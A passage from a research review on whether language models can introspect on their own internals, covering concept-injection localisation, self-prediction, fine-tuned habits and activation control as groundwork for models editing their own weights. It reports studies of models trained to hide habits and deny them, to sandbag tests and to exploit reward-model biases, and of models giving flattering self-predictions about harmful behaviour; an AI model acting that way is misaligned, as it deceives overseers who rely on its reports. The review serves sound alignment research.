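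When a model misidentifies a fault, the failure of its edit may not be obvious. If the fault lies along a direction t and the editor completely removes a different direction u, a share 1 − c² of the fault's signal along t remains, where c is the cosine similarity between the two. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.99 between the directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. Removing the second direction by mistake would still remove 98% of the fault there, but it would also make the model reluctant to agree with anything. At layer 25, where the similarity was about 0.07, the same mistake would leave 99.5% of the fault in place and remove the model's agreement with true claims. If the model then checked only whether the trait it had named was gone, the edit would pass even though the fault remained.

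## Localisation: can it say where the change lies?

After correctly naming a fault, an editor still has to identify where to make the change. Localisation means correctly reporting where an alteration or feature lies, and "where" can mean at least five things.

| Where | Example | Have researchers tested models' reports of it? | Does an editor of weights need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The fourth sentence of the prompt | Yes | No |
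| Token position | The sixth of ten listed words | Yes | No |
| Layer | Layer 17 | Barely | Yes |
| Direction | One vector of 1,024 numbers | Only through names and labels | Yes |
| Weight matrix | The matrix at the end of layer 17's MLP | We know of no test | Yes |

The same weights process every sentence and token position in a text, so a report that something is wrong in sentence 4 doesn't identify which weights to change.

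### Which sentence

Hahami and colleagues found that a general push towards "yes" explained their yes/no results. They then tested localisation, where such a push cannot help a model choose a number from 1 to 10. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten short sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and wrote the start of the model's answer, leaving it to supply the sentence number. They targeted each sentence in a list in turn, so a preference for one number could not raise the score above the 10% expected by chance.

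The model identified the sentence that received the injection in 88% of trials when the injection was at layer 2, and in 76% at layer 3. From layer 11 onwards, it did no better than chance. In a second test, two sentences received the same concept at different strengths, and the model had to identify the stronger injection. At layer 3, its accuracy was 83% for strengths 3 and 7 and 73% for strengths 2 and 6, compared with 50% for guessing. From layer 15 onwards, its average accuracy was 47%.

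Hahami and colleagues suggest that late injections fail because the model needs many layers to turn a disturbance into an answer. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention towards the altered sentence, but the correct answer emerged slowly. In a five-sentence version, the logit lens gave that answer 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20, so an injection at layer 20 leaves too few layers. The researchers also say that the network gradually shrinks the disturbance, but this explains the late failures less convincingly, because an early injection passes through more of the layers that shrink it.

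The strength of the injection may also matter. Activations usually get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a relatively smaller change in later layers. Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each injection to the length of the activations at its layer, but still found a steep drop in accuracy. OLMo 3 32B located 89.6% of injections at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6, where a linear probe still located 83.1%. Later layers would matter more for editing character traits, because the directions for related traits can separate there, as they did in Qwen3-30B.

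Meaningless noise is easier to locate. Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout or Gaussian noise to one of two sentences and asked eight models which sentence had been altered. When the change was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. Most still reached 90% when the sentence was only three tokens long. At the same strengths, the models could still say which of two sentences was about dogs, so they were not just picking the altered sentence regardless of the question.

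### Training small models to locate injections

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models on the ten-sentence task. They injected concepts at randomly chosen layers and strengths, and rewarded only the correct sentence number. They tested the models on 50 concepts absent from training. The table averages over many layers and strengths, including poor ones, so the untrained 8B model scores far below 88%.

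| Model | Right sentence, before training | After | Stronger injection, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The ability to locate an injection transferred to new concepts, most strongly in the smallest model. Part of the difference between models may come from the choice of training layers. Training covered layers 0 to 15, which is all of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model, whereas the test covered all depths.

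The paper also reports that training transferred to the strength comparison, which the models never practised. The 1B model's best average was 52.2%, barely above guessing, and came from a version that also learned to name the concept. No version of the larger models averaged more than 52.6%. However, at its best combination of layer and strengths, the 1B model went from 49.9% to 100%, so there was some transfer in some conditions. Training on random vectors instead of concepts raised the 1B model's localisation score only to 14.9%. The side effects were small, with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

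### Which token: gates and routers

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked for a more exact location and traced how models produce it. Each prompt listed ten words with labels. The researchers injected a concept at one word or at none, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output to draw on. These are the results with the labels 0 to 9 in order:

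| Model | Concept injected: right position | Nothing injected: "none" | Random direction injected: right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The first column describes easy cases, because Zou and colleagues searched the models' English vocabulary for the 300 concepts each model located best and also chose the layer and strength that worked best. The labels also made a large difference. When the digits were in random order, Llama reported a position on 87% of prompts that contained no injection.

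The researchers copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into another and found that two small groups of heads account for most of the effect.

- **Gate heads** are 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3–4% of each model's total. They influence whether the model reports a position at all. Giving them their normal outputs during an injection made the model answer "none" far more often.
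- **Router heads** are one or two heads in a single later layer. They help to select the position. When an injection occurs, they attend more to the token just after the altered one, and forcing them to attend elsewhere tended to change the answer to match.

One experiment set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. But when the gate heads had their normal outputs, giving the router heads a position did not fully restore the reports, so a model can represent the right location and still answer "none".

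The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. Well-located concepts changed the heads' inputs only slightly more than poorly located ones did, with the main change in the keys 1.08–1.22 times as large. But the heads' queries, which determine what they attend to, picked up that change 1.20–1.80 times as strongly for well-located concepts. So a model may fail to locate even a large fault if it lies along a direction that the gate heads pick up weakly.

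Zou and colleagues take the failure with random directions as evidence that the mechanism responds to what they injected and not merely to a disturbance. That may be true for this task, but not of models in general. Fornasiere and colleagues' models located random noise almost perfectly, and OLMo located random directions at layer 6 in 32.6% of trials, against 11.1% by chance. In those experiments, the researchers altered whole sentences and didn't list "none" as an answer, whereas Zou and colleagues altered a single token, at settings they had chosen to suit concept vectors.

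### Which layer

Attention is well suited to finding the token position of a change, because each head assigns a separate weight to every earlier token. A transformer has no similar mechanism for finding the layer, because later layers receive only the sum of the earlier outputs. A model would have to infer the layer from what the change looks like by the time it reaches those later layers.

Li and colleagues show that activations contain some information about where in the model they came from. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text and an activation vector, and trained it to say which token and which of four blocks of layers the vector came from. It got both right 98.7% of the time. However, they supplied the vector as an input, so the model didn't have to find anything unusual in its own processing. Naming a block also only narrows the location to eight layers, which contain 16 output matrices.

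Features may be harder to locate. When Li and colleagues gave their trained explainer the wrong layer number for a feature, about 75% of the words in the description stayed the same. They suggest that features in different layers share roughly similar spaces. If so, a model could describe a feature well without being able to identify its layer.

Ferrara came closer to asking models where in the network a change lies. Ferrara altered points in the residual stream, attention heads and autoencoder features of three open models at six depths, from layer 8 to layer 31. One of the questions asked where the change had occurred. Overall, the models' reports were no better than guesses, and this finding held across depths, components and types of question.

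### Predicting the effect of a change

An editor could also locate a trait by predicting which changes would affect it. Among existing tests that swap activations, Li and colleagues' second set of experiments comes closest to testing this skill. They gave Qwen3-8B an unfinished fact, such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers. They then replaced its activations at one token and one block of layers with those from another sentence, such as one about Rome. A trained explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In a similar test on inputs, the explainer had to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer.

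| Change and model to be explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activations replaced, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Hint removed, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Hint removed, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Without training, Qwen got only 5.0% of its own activation changes exactly right. But the advantage in predicting itself doesn't depend much on reading the activations. An explainer version of Qwen that never saw the replacement activation still scored 59.9%, more than Llama scored when it saw the activation. Leaving out the layer made no difference (65.0%), perhaps because the activation already reveals which layer it is. Qwen's advantage was largest for the removed hint, which involves no location inside the network. The model seems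 to have a good deal of information about how it tends to answer, and this helps it predict the effects of internal changes.

These tests included no close relative of the model being explained, so similarity between the explainer and that model could again account for the result. An additional experiment on feature descriptions is consistent with this explanation. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 when it described its own features, lower than its instruction-tuned relative (57.1) but higher than Llama-3.1-8B (34.5).

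Self-explanation needed fewer examples than explanation by an unrelated model. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for describing its own unseen features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final score for describing Llama's, which was lower. This would help an editor with few labelled features. It would help less with predicting the effects of a change, because predicting them takes a run of the model, as does making the change and observing the result.

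### An information budget

We can compare how much information an editor needs with how much a report contains. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

| Choice | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| One of 10 sentences | 3.3 |
| One of the 48 output matrices in Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5.6 |
| One of 64 layers | 6 |
| One of 16,384 catalogued features | 14 |
| One of 131,072 features, the catalogue for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | 17 |
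| Any direction in 1,024 dimensions, to within a cosine similarity of 0.9 | about 1,200 |

The last row assumes that the editor has no catalogue. In d dimensions, the share of all directions whose cosine similarity to a target is at least c is roughly (1 − c²)^(d/2), so the number of bits needed to find one is about:

−(d/2) log₂(1 − c²)

With d = 1,024 and c = 0.9, this is −512 × log₂ 0.19, or about 1,227 bits. Removing a direction that close to the fault would still leave 19% of the fault's signal. Catalogues and names matter because no spoken report could contain a direction in this form.

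In a model with 64 layers and 16,384 catalogued features in each, picking out one feature in one layer takes 6 + 14 = 20 bits, because there are 1,048,576 candidates. The reports in *Latent Introspection* carried 0.61 to 1.05 bits about the injected concept, and 1.66 at best. One bit cuts the list to 524,288. This would halve the work for a tool that had to test every candidate, but it falls far short of locating the change.

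The comparison is somewhat unfair to introspection. With only nine concepts to choose from, even a perfect report in *Latent Introspection* would have carried just 3.17 bits. Other reports carry more. If a model chooses correctly among N equally common options with accuracy a, and H(a) is the entropy of being right or wrong, its answers carry at least:

log₂ N − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(N − 1)

For Llama-3.1-8B's best result on ten sentences, this gives 3.32 − 0.53 − 0.38 ≈ 2.4 bits. For its average of 16.8% in the fine-tuning study, the minimum is only 0.03 bits. Rivera and Africa's trained Qwen2.5-7B, which named 71.4% of 121 new concepts without a list to choose from, conveyed at least 4 bits. None of this information identifies a layer or a matrix. Combining answers to repeated questions would help locate the change only if those answers contained new information about its location.

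### From a name to a direction

The budget matters much less if a name is enough, because a tool can turn a name into a direction. *Latent Introspection* made its "cats" vector using only the prompts "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", with various openings for the answer. All the vector's numbers came from the model's activations, so nobody had to describe the direction in words.

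Introspection might then supply the name and a tool the coordinates. Suppose Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly reports a pull towards exaggerated praise:

1. The tool collects 20 reviews with exaggerated praise and 20 fair reviews of the same essays.
2. It runs the model on all 40 and subtracts the average activations. Each run passes through every layer, so this gives a candidate direction at all 24 layers.
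3. It weakens each direction in turn and measures how much the praise drops, which identifies the layers that matter.
4. It measures how much each of the 48 output matrices writes along the chosen direction, and edits those that write the most.

An editor with tools takes only the name from the model's report and finds the layer, the direction and the matrix by measurement. The lack of evidence that models can report those three is therefore not a serious obstacle for such an editor.

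This division of labour has weaknesses. Prompting the model to talk about flattery may produce a direction for discussing flattery rather than for doing it, so the tool needs examples of the behavior. A model that flatters may also choose poor examples, because it may rate exaggerated praise as fair. Some faults, such as a matrix with corrupted values, have no everyday name, and an editor has to find them by measurement. The name also doesn't have to come from introspection, since another model could supply it after reading the reviews.

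If a model could report which sentence of a long prompt had triggered a trait, the tool could run the prompt with and without that sentence and subtract the activations. But no one has shown that the ability to locate injected disturbances extends to natural triggers. In a ten-sentence prompt, the tool could also find the trigger without the model's report, by deleting each sentence in turn.

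## Reporting dispositions acquired in training

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a passing state, but a self-edit usually targets a lasting disposition. Asking a model about a habit may not trigger the habit, so the model needs information about how it behaves in other contexts. Researchers can test for this information by measuring an existing habit, or creating one through fine-tuning, and then comparing the model's description of the habit with its behavior.

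### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a hypothetical prompt and asked for a property of the answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it would be even. The models had to reply without written reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behavior, then trained a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behavior. Both models then predicted the first model's answers on six sets of tasks that were not used in training.

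| Model to be predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall but still predicted Llama worse than Llama predicted itself. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. On prompts where the model's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about its earlier behavior could not have produced this result.

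Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why models failed on long answers. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would add little for an editor, since it could run the prompt and read the answer.

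Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o on the trait most like the flattery habit. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answer, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Later tests had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* used the same design and found no such advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find an advantage for models' own explanations. Access to written reasoning can't fully explain it, because it held even for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing before they answer. But neither that comparison nor the one by Binder and colleagues included a near-identical model, so similarity could explain both results.

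### The near-twin test on grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did include near-identical models. Their 21 open models ranged from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and some were copies of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting weights. The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences that differed only in a grammatical detail:

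direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model gives "The cats sleep" a hundred times the probability of "The cats sleeps", its direct preference, the difference between the two log probabilities, is log 100 ≈ 4.6. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated the same difference for the answers "1" and "2". If the model's answers draw on its own probabilities, the two measurements should correlate, and more strongly than its answers correlate with the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

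A model's answers tracked its own preferences no better than they tracked those of a nearly identical model. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and directly measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The result was the same when models chose the next word of a text, including nonsense sentences and random word sequences that have no correct continuation. The models did well on grammar by both measures, so they had understood the questions.

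Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict their own behavior, a step Binder and colleagues had found necessary, and they tested knowledge of grammar, which is not much like a habit. Their result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that a model's answers about itself can be sensible and mostly correct even when they are not based on the quantity they are supposed to describe.

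### Habits learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky lotteries or writing insecure code, without any description of it. They then asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt. The models could often describe what they had learned. Lindsey quotes a model that described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

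*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats these experiments on open models with very small changes to the weights. It uses LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds an adapter, the product BA of two thin matrices. In the smallest version, B is a single column, so everything the adapter adds lies along one direction. The paper also tests a single steering vector in place of the adapter. One of the habits came from a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. The table shows how often the models' answers described the habit correctly.

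| Habit | Model | Smallest adapter, one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 61% |

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) had already found that a trained steering vector could produce accurate self-descriptions in the risk experiment. Lindsey takes this as a sign that awareness of habits comes partly from a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts.

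A simpler explanation is that the vector promotes the concept of risk. This would make the model choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The choice and the description would share a cause, but the description would not depend on any information about the model's choices. For insecure code, Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the original training texts may already link such code with statements about writing it. Bozoukov and colleagues' other results fit these explanations. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost perpendicular, and a vector for one habit rarely produced a description of the other, so the models did not seem to rely on a general direction for self-knowledge.

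For an editor, the choice between these explanations matters most when the model has to describe a habit that has no familiar label.

### Putting numbers on a preference

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that they could not have guessed from a label. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two items of one type, such as condos for Macbeth. Each character gives random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes and picks the option with the higher total:

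total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x is an attribute's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To take just two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 8 = 32, and one with values of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 72 − 36 = 36, so Macbeth chooses the second.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights each character gave to the attributes. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and the learned weights.

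| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Going by the squared correlation, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its learned weights before the practice and 55% after it. Common sense cannot explain this accuracy, because the original models scored low. Practice also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught. GPT-4o's correlation for these rose from 0.46 to 0.71, though here common sense about what a character would want could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

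Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Correct reports alone can't show whether they did, because learning to make the choices might have separately taught them to give the right numbers, as in causal bypassing.

### A shared cause for the choice and the report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models to look for a shared cause inside the network. They trained the models only on choices. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. If the model had edited itself at the early stage, it would have relied on a mostly wrong account of preferences it already acted on.

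Not all models show this delay. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices but never gave accurate reports, and those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of their preferences. In Gemma-4 models, accurate reports either developed along with the choices or did not develop at all. When the researchers let the 32B Qwen model reason in writing before it reported, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have worked through some choices in its reasoning and inferred its preferences from them, which would not require introspection.

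How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on which layers store them. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. They then trained adapters on only some of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers led to much more accurate reports than training all 40, while training only later layers gave reports with a correlation of zero or below. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the existing reporting mechanisms to use it.

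To test for a shared cause directly, one could switch off each part of a network in turn and see whether the choice and the report both change. This takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the parts together:

1. The researchers train a small adapter on one new character's choices.
2. They turn the adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps. At each step, they multiply each component's output by its gradient, which measures how much a slight change in that output would affect the answer.
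3. They average these products to get a score for each component, once for prompts that ask for a choice and once for prompts that ask for a report.
4. They calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

Suppose three components score (4, 1, 0) for the choice. If they score (3, 2, 0) for the report, the similarity is 14 / √(17 × 13) ≈ 0.94, so largely the same components produce both. If they score (0, 1, 4) for the report, the similarity is 1/17 ≈ 0.06.

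The researchers compared 32 pairs of adapters trained on the same data. In each pair, one adapter was built on the early, inaccurate version of the model and the other on the later, accurate version. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both the report and the choice. In the others, layer 38 still mattered most for the report, but layer 49 mattered most for the choice.

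Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good causal evidence that their choices and reports share a source. It does not show that a model represents the preference as its own, since it could use a stored fact such as "Prometheus likes quiet hotels" for both tasks.

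The method is better at separating groups of models than at separating individual ones, because the scores overlap. Across 100 characters in the early version of the model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.20. A high score is evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score is little evidence either way.

### Training models to state what they have learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own habits. They made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each fine-tuned to have a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter jointly on these versions so that any version with it attached would state its own habit. The correct answer differed between versions, so the adapter had to draw on what each version had learned. Finally, they used DPO to favor accurate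 reports over invented ones.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. The table shows its results on harder cases.

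| Trained behavior | What the adapter recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training | 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter | The goal behind the habits |
| Answering harmful requests written in cipher | Willingness to comply, at least once in 7 of 9 models | Any mention of the cipher |
| Deliberately underperforming on tests | Underperformance, in 33.0% of answers | The right topics and triggers; it also claimed underperformance in 15.8% of answers from comparable models without it |

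False alarms are a serious weakness. When a model has none of the habits the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report them anyway. At the rates in the table, if 1 in 10 models deliberately underperformed, a single report of underperformance would be right only about 19% of the time.

The adapter is also better at describing recent habits than old ones. When Shenoy and colleagues added two habits after training the adapter, it described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the habits were already in the base model during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A self-editing model might well be looking for a habit it has had since its original training.

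A much smaller change also helps. In Qwen3-14B, adding a fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. The model therefore seems to contain the information already, as Ferrara found for injected changes. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect in the strict sense, because they did not test whether another model could learn to give the same reports.

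### Habits nobody implanted

Most of these experiments used habits that researchers had recently and deliberately taught the models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied the existing behavior of 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In nine tests of behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules, they asked each model how often it would show the behavior in different situations, then compared its predictions with measured rates.

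| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given those questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Models therefore predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On some tests, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering, and they estimated rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer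 under pressure in any subject, but its measured rate varied between subjects.

These results make it less likely that a model's self-reports would reveal an ordinary habit. They don't contradict Betley and colleagues' findings, because a model could correctly describe itself as risk-seeking and still fail to predict which situations make it take risks. Training a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a separate model predicted behavior better than the model itself when both were given the same record.

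### Knowing a trait without knowing the weights

Even an accurate report of a disposition doesn't identify which weights to change. In Bozoukov and colleagues' risk experiment, Gemma-2-9B described itself correctly every time. The researchers knew that the whole habit came from one matrix in layer 19, but an answer such as "risk" doesn't identify that matrix. Atkinson and colleagues' models gave more detailed reports, with five numbers per character, but these described the preferences, not where the model stored them. Atkinson's team had to find the relevant layers by measurement.

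Even with the correct name for a disposition, an editor can choose the wrong direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for risk-taking in four open models, some from descriptions of risk-takers or personality types and others from the models' own choices in two gambling tasks. They then measured how each vector affected the models' choices and their answers to two questionnaires.

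Vectors from descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not change choices in any of the 40 combinations with gambling tasks. Vectors from the models' choices changed choices in all 16 combinations and had only weak effects on the questionnaires. These vectors were specific to a task and kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. The directions that changed the reports were nearly perpendicular to those that changed the choices. Combining the two kinds of vector often made a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

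This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that one trained vector could produce both risky choices and accurate self-descriptions. The results may differ because the researchers made the vectors differently, or because choosing between lotteries is more closely associated with the word "risk" than deciding how many cards to turn over. Either way, an editor can't assume that the direction behind a self-description also drives the behavior, so it would have to check its edit with the gambling tasks as well as the questionnaires.

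## Changing one's own activations without tools

A model that can't report where a trait is stored may still be able to change its activations while it processes a text. The simplest way is to follow an instruction such as "think about the sea", which requires no knowledge of layers or activation directions.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

In a fourth experiment, Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while they wrote. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the written sentence and the concept vector for that word, and used vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

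Every model represented the word above baseline when instructed to think about it, and most did even when instructed not to. In every model, the representation was stronger with the instruction to think about the word. People show a similar "white bear" effect, thinking of a white bear more often after being told not to.

The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation had returned to baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at that layer. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next word, and that this overwhelms every other signal in the last layers.

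Incentives such as "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" had nearly the same effect as direct instructions. But "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no difference, so the effect doesn't come merely from positive or negative wording near the concept.

In Lindsey's proposed mechanism, some attention heads probably copy a little information from every earlier word, which would explain why "aquariums" is present in the activations even after an instruction to avoid it. An instruction or incentive could mark the word as important, so that these heads copy more information from it. Models probably developed this mechanism to talk about requested topics. It doesn't require a model to register its own state, and Lindsey says that this kind of control may not involve introspection.

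Models can also do calculations they don't write out, so copying can't be the whole explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in the later layers and "seven" in the layers after those. Neither number was in the prompt or the output.

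### Strength and timing, but not location

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated Lindsey's task with 25 open models that had between 4 and 744 billion parameters. They measured how much of the concept each activation contained, and expressed the effect of an instruction as:

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

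A d′ of 2 means the instruction shifted the concept's measured strength by twice its normal variation between sentences. The table gives results for four of the models. In the fourth column, the instruction was to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. A score of 1 in that column means the measured strengths were always in the right order.

| Model | Raising the concept (d′) | Pushing it below its usual level (d′) | Ordering four intensities | Confining it to one layer (d′) |
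|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 11.3 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Models could also concentrate the concept in a particular part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but none could restrict it to a certain layer when instructed. Kowalski and colleagues note that this may be hard for any transformer, because control works best in the deep half of the network and later layers can't change earlier ones. Models can therefore control how strongly and roughly when they represent a concept, but not at which layer, and editing weights requires choosing a layer.

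Larger models were not better at this. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score of the 25 models, and some of the newest models scored near the bottom. The scores of two OLMo models rose during training, mostly before post-training, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

Most models could bring a concept back to roughly its usual level when told not to think about it. Lindsey found that the concept stayed above baseline, but the two studies measured different things. In Gemma-3-27B, the cosine similarity also stayed above baseline in the later layers, but the activation vectors became shorter, so the total amount of the concept was close to normal.

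Few models pushed a concept far below its usual level, as a model would have to do to suppress a habit. The test may underestimate this ability because a model copying a sentence about a bus has little reason to represent bread, so there was little to suppress. A model reviewing an essay would likely have more praise-related activation to suppress.

The extra concept was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the", perhaps because these tokens need less of the model's capacity. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) found the same pattern in Show-o2, which handles both text and images. The researchers turned its activations into pictures while it copied a sentence and thought about an object. Of the 105 combinations of token and layer that showed the right object, 97 were at the word "the".

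### Control through a score

In all these experiments, the prompt named the concept. Neurofeedback can test control over directions that have no name. In human neurofeedback, a scanner measures brain activity and a computer turns it into a score, such as the size of a circle on a screen. People learn to make the circle larger without knowing which brain activity determines its size.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They showed each model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behavior. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, that depended on the model's own activations along a chosen direction. The model then did one of three tasks:

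- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a new sentence whose activations match a given label.
- **Implicit control:** shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers had chosen.

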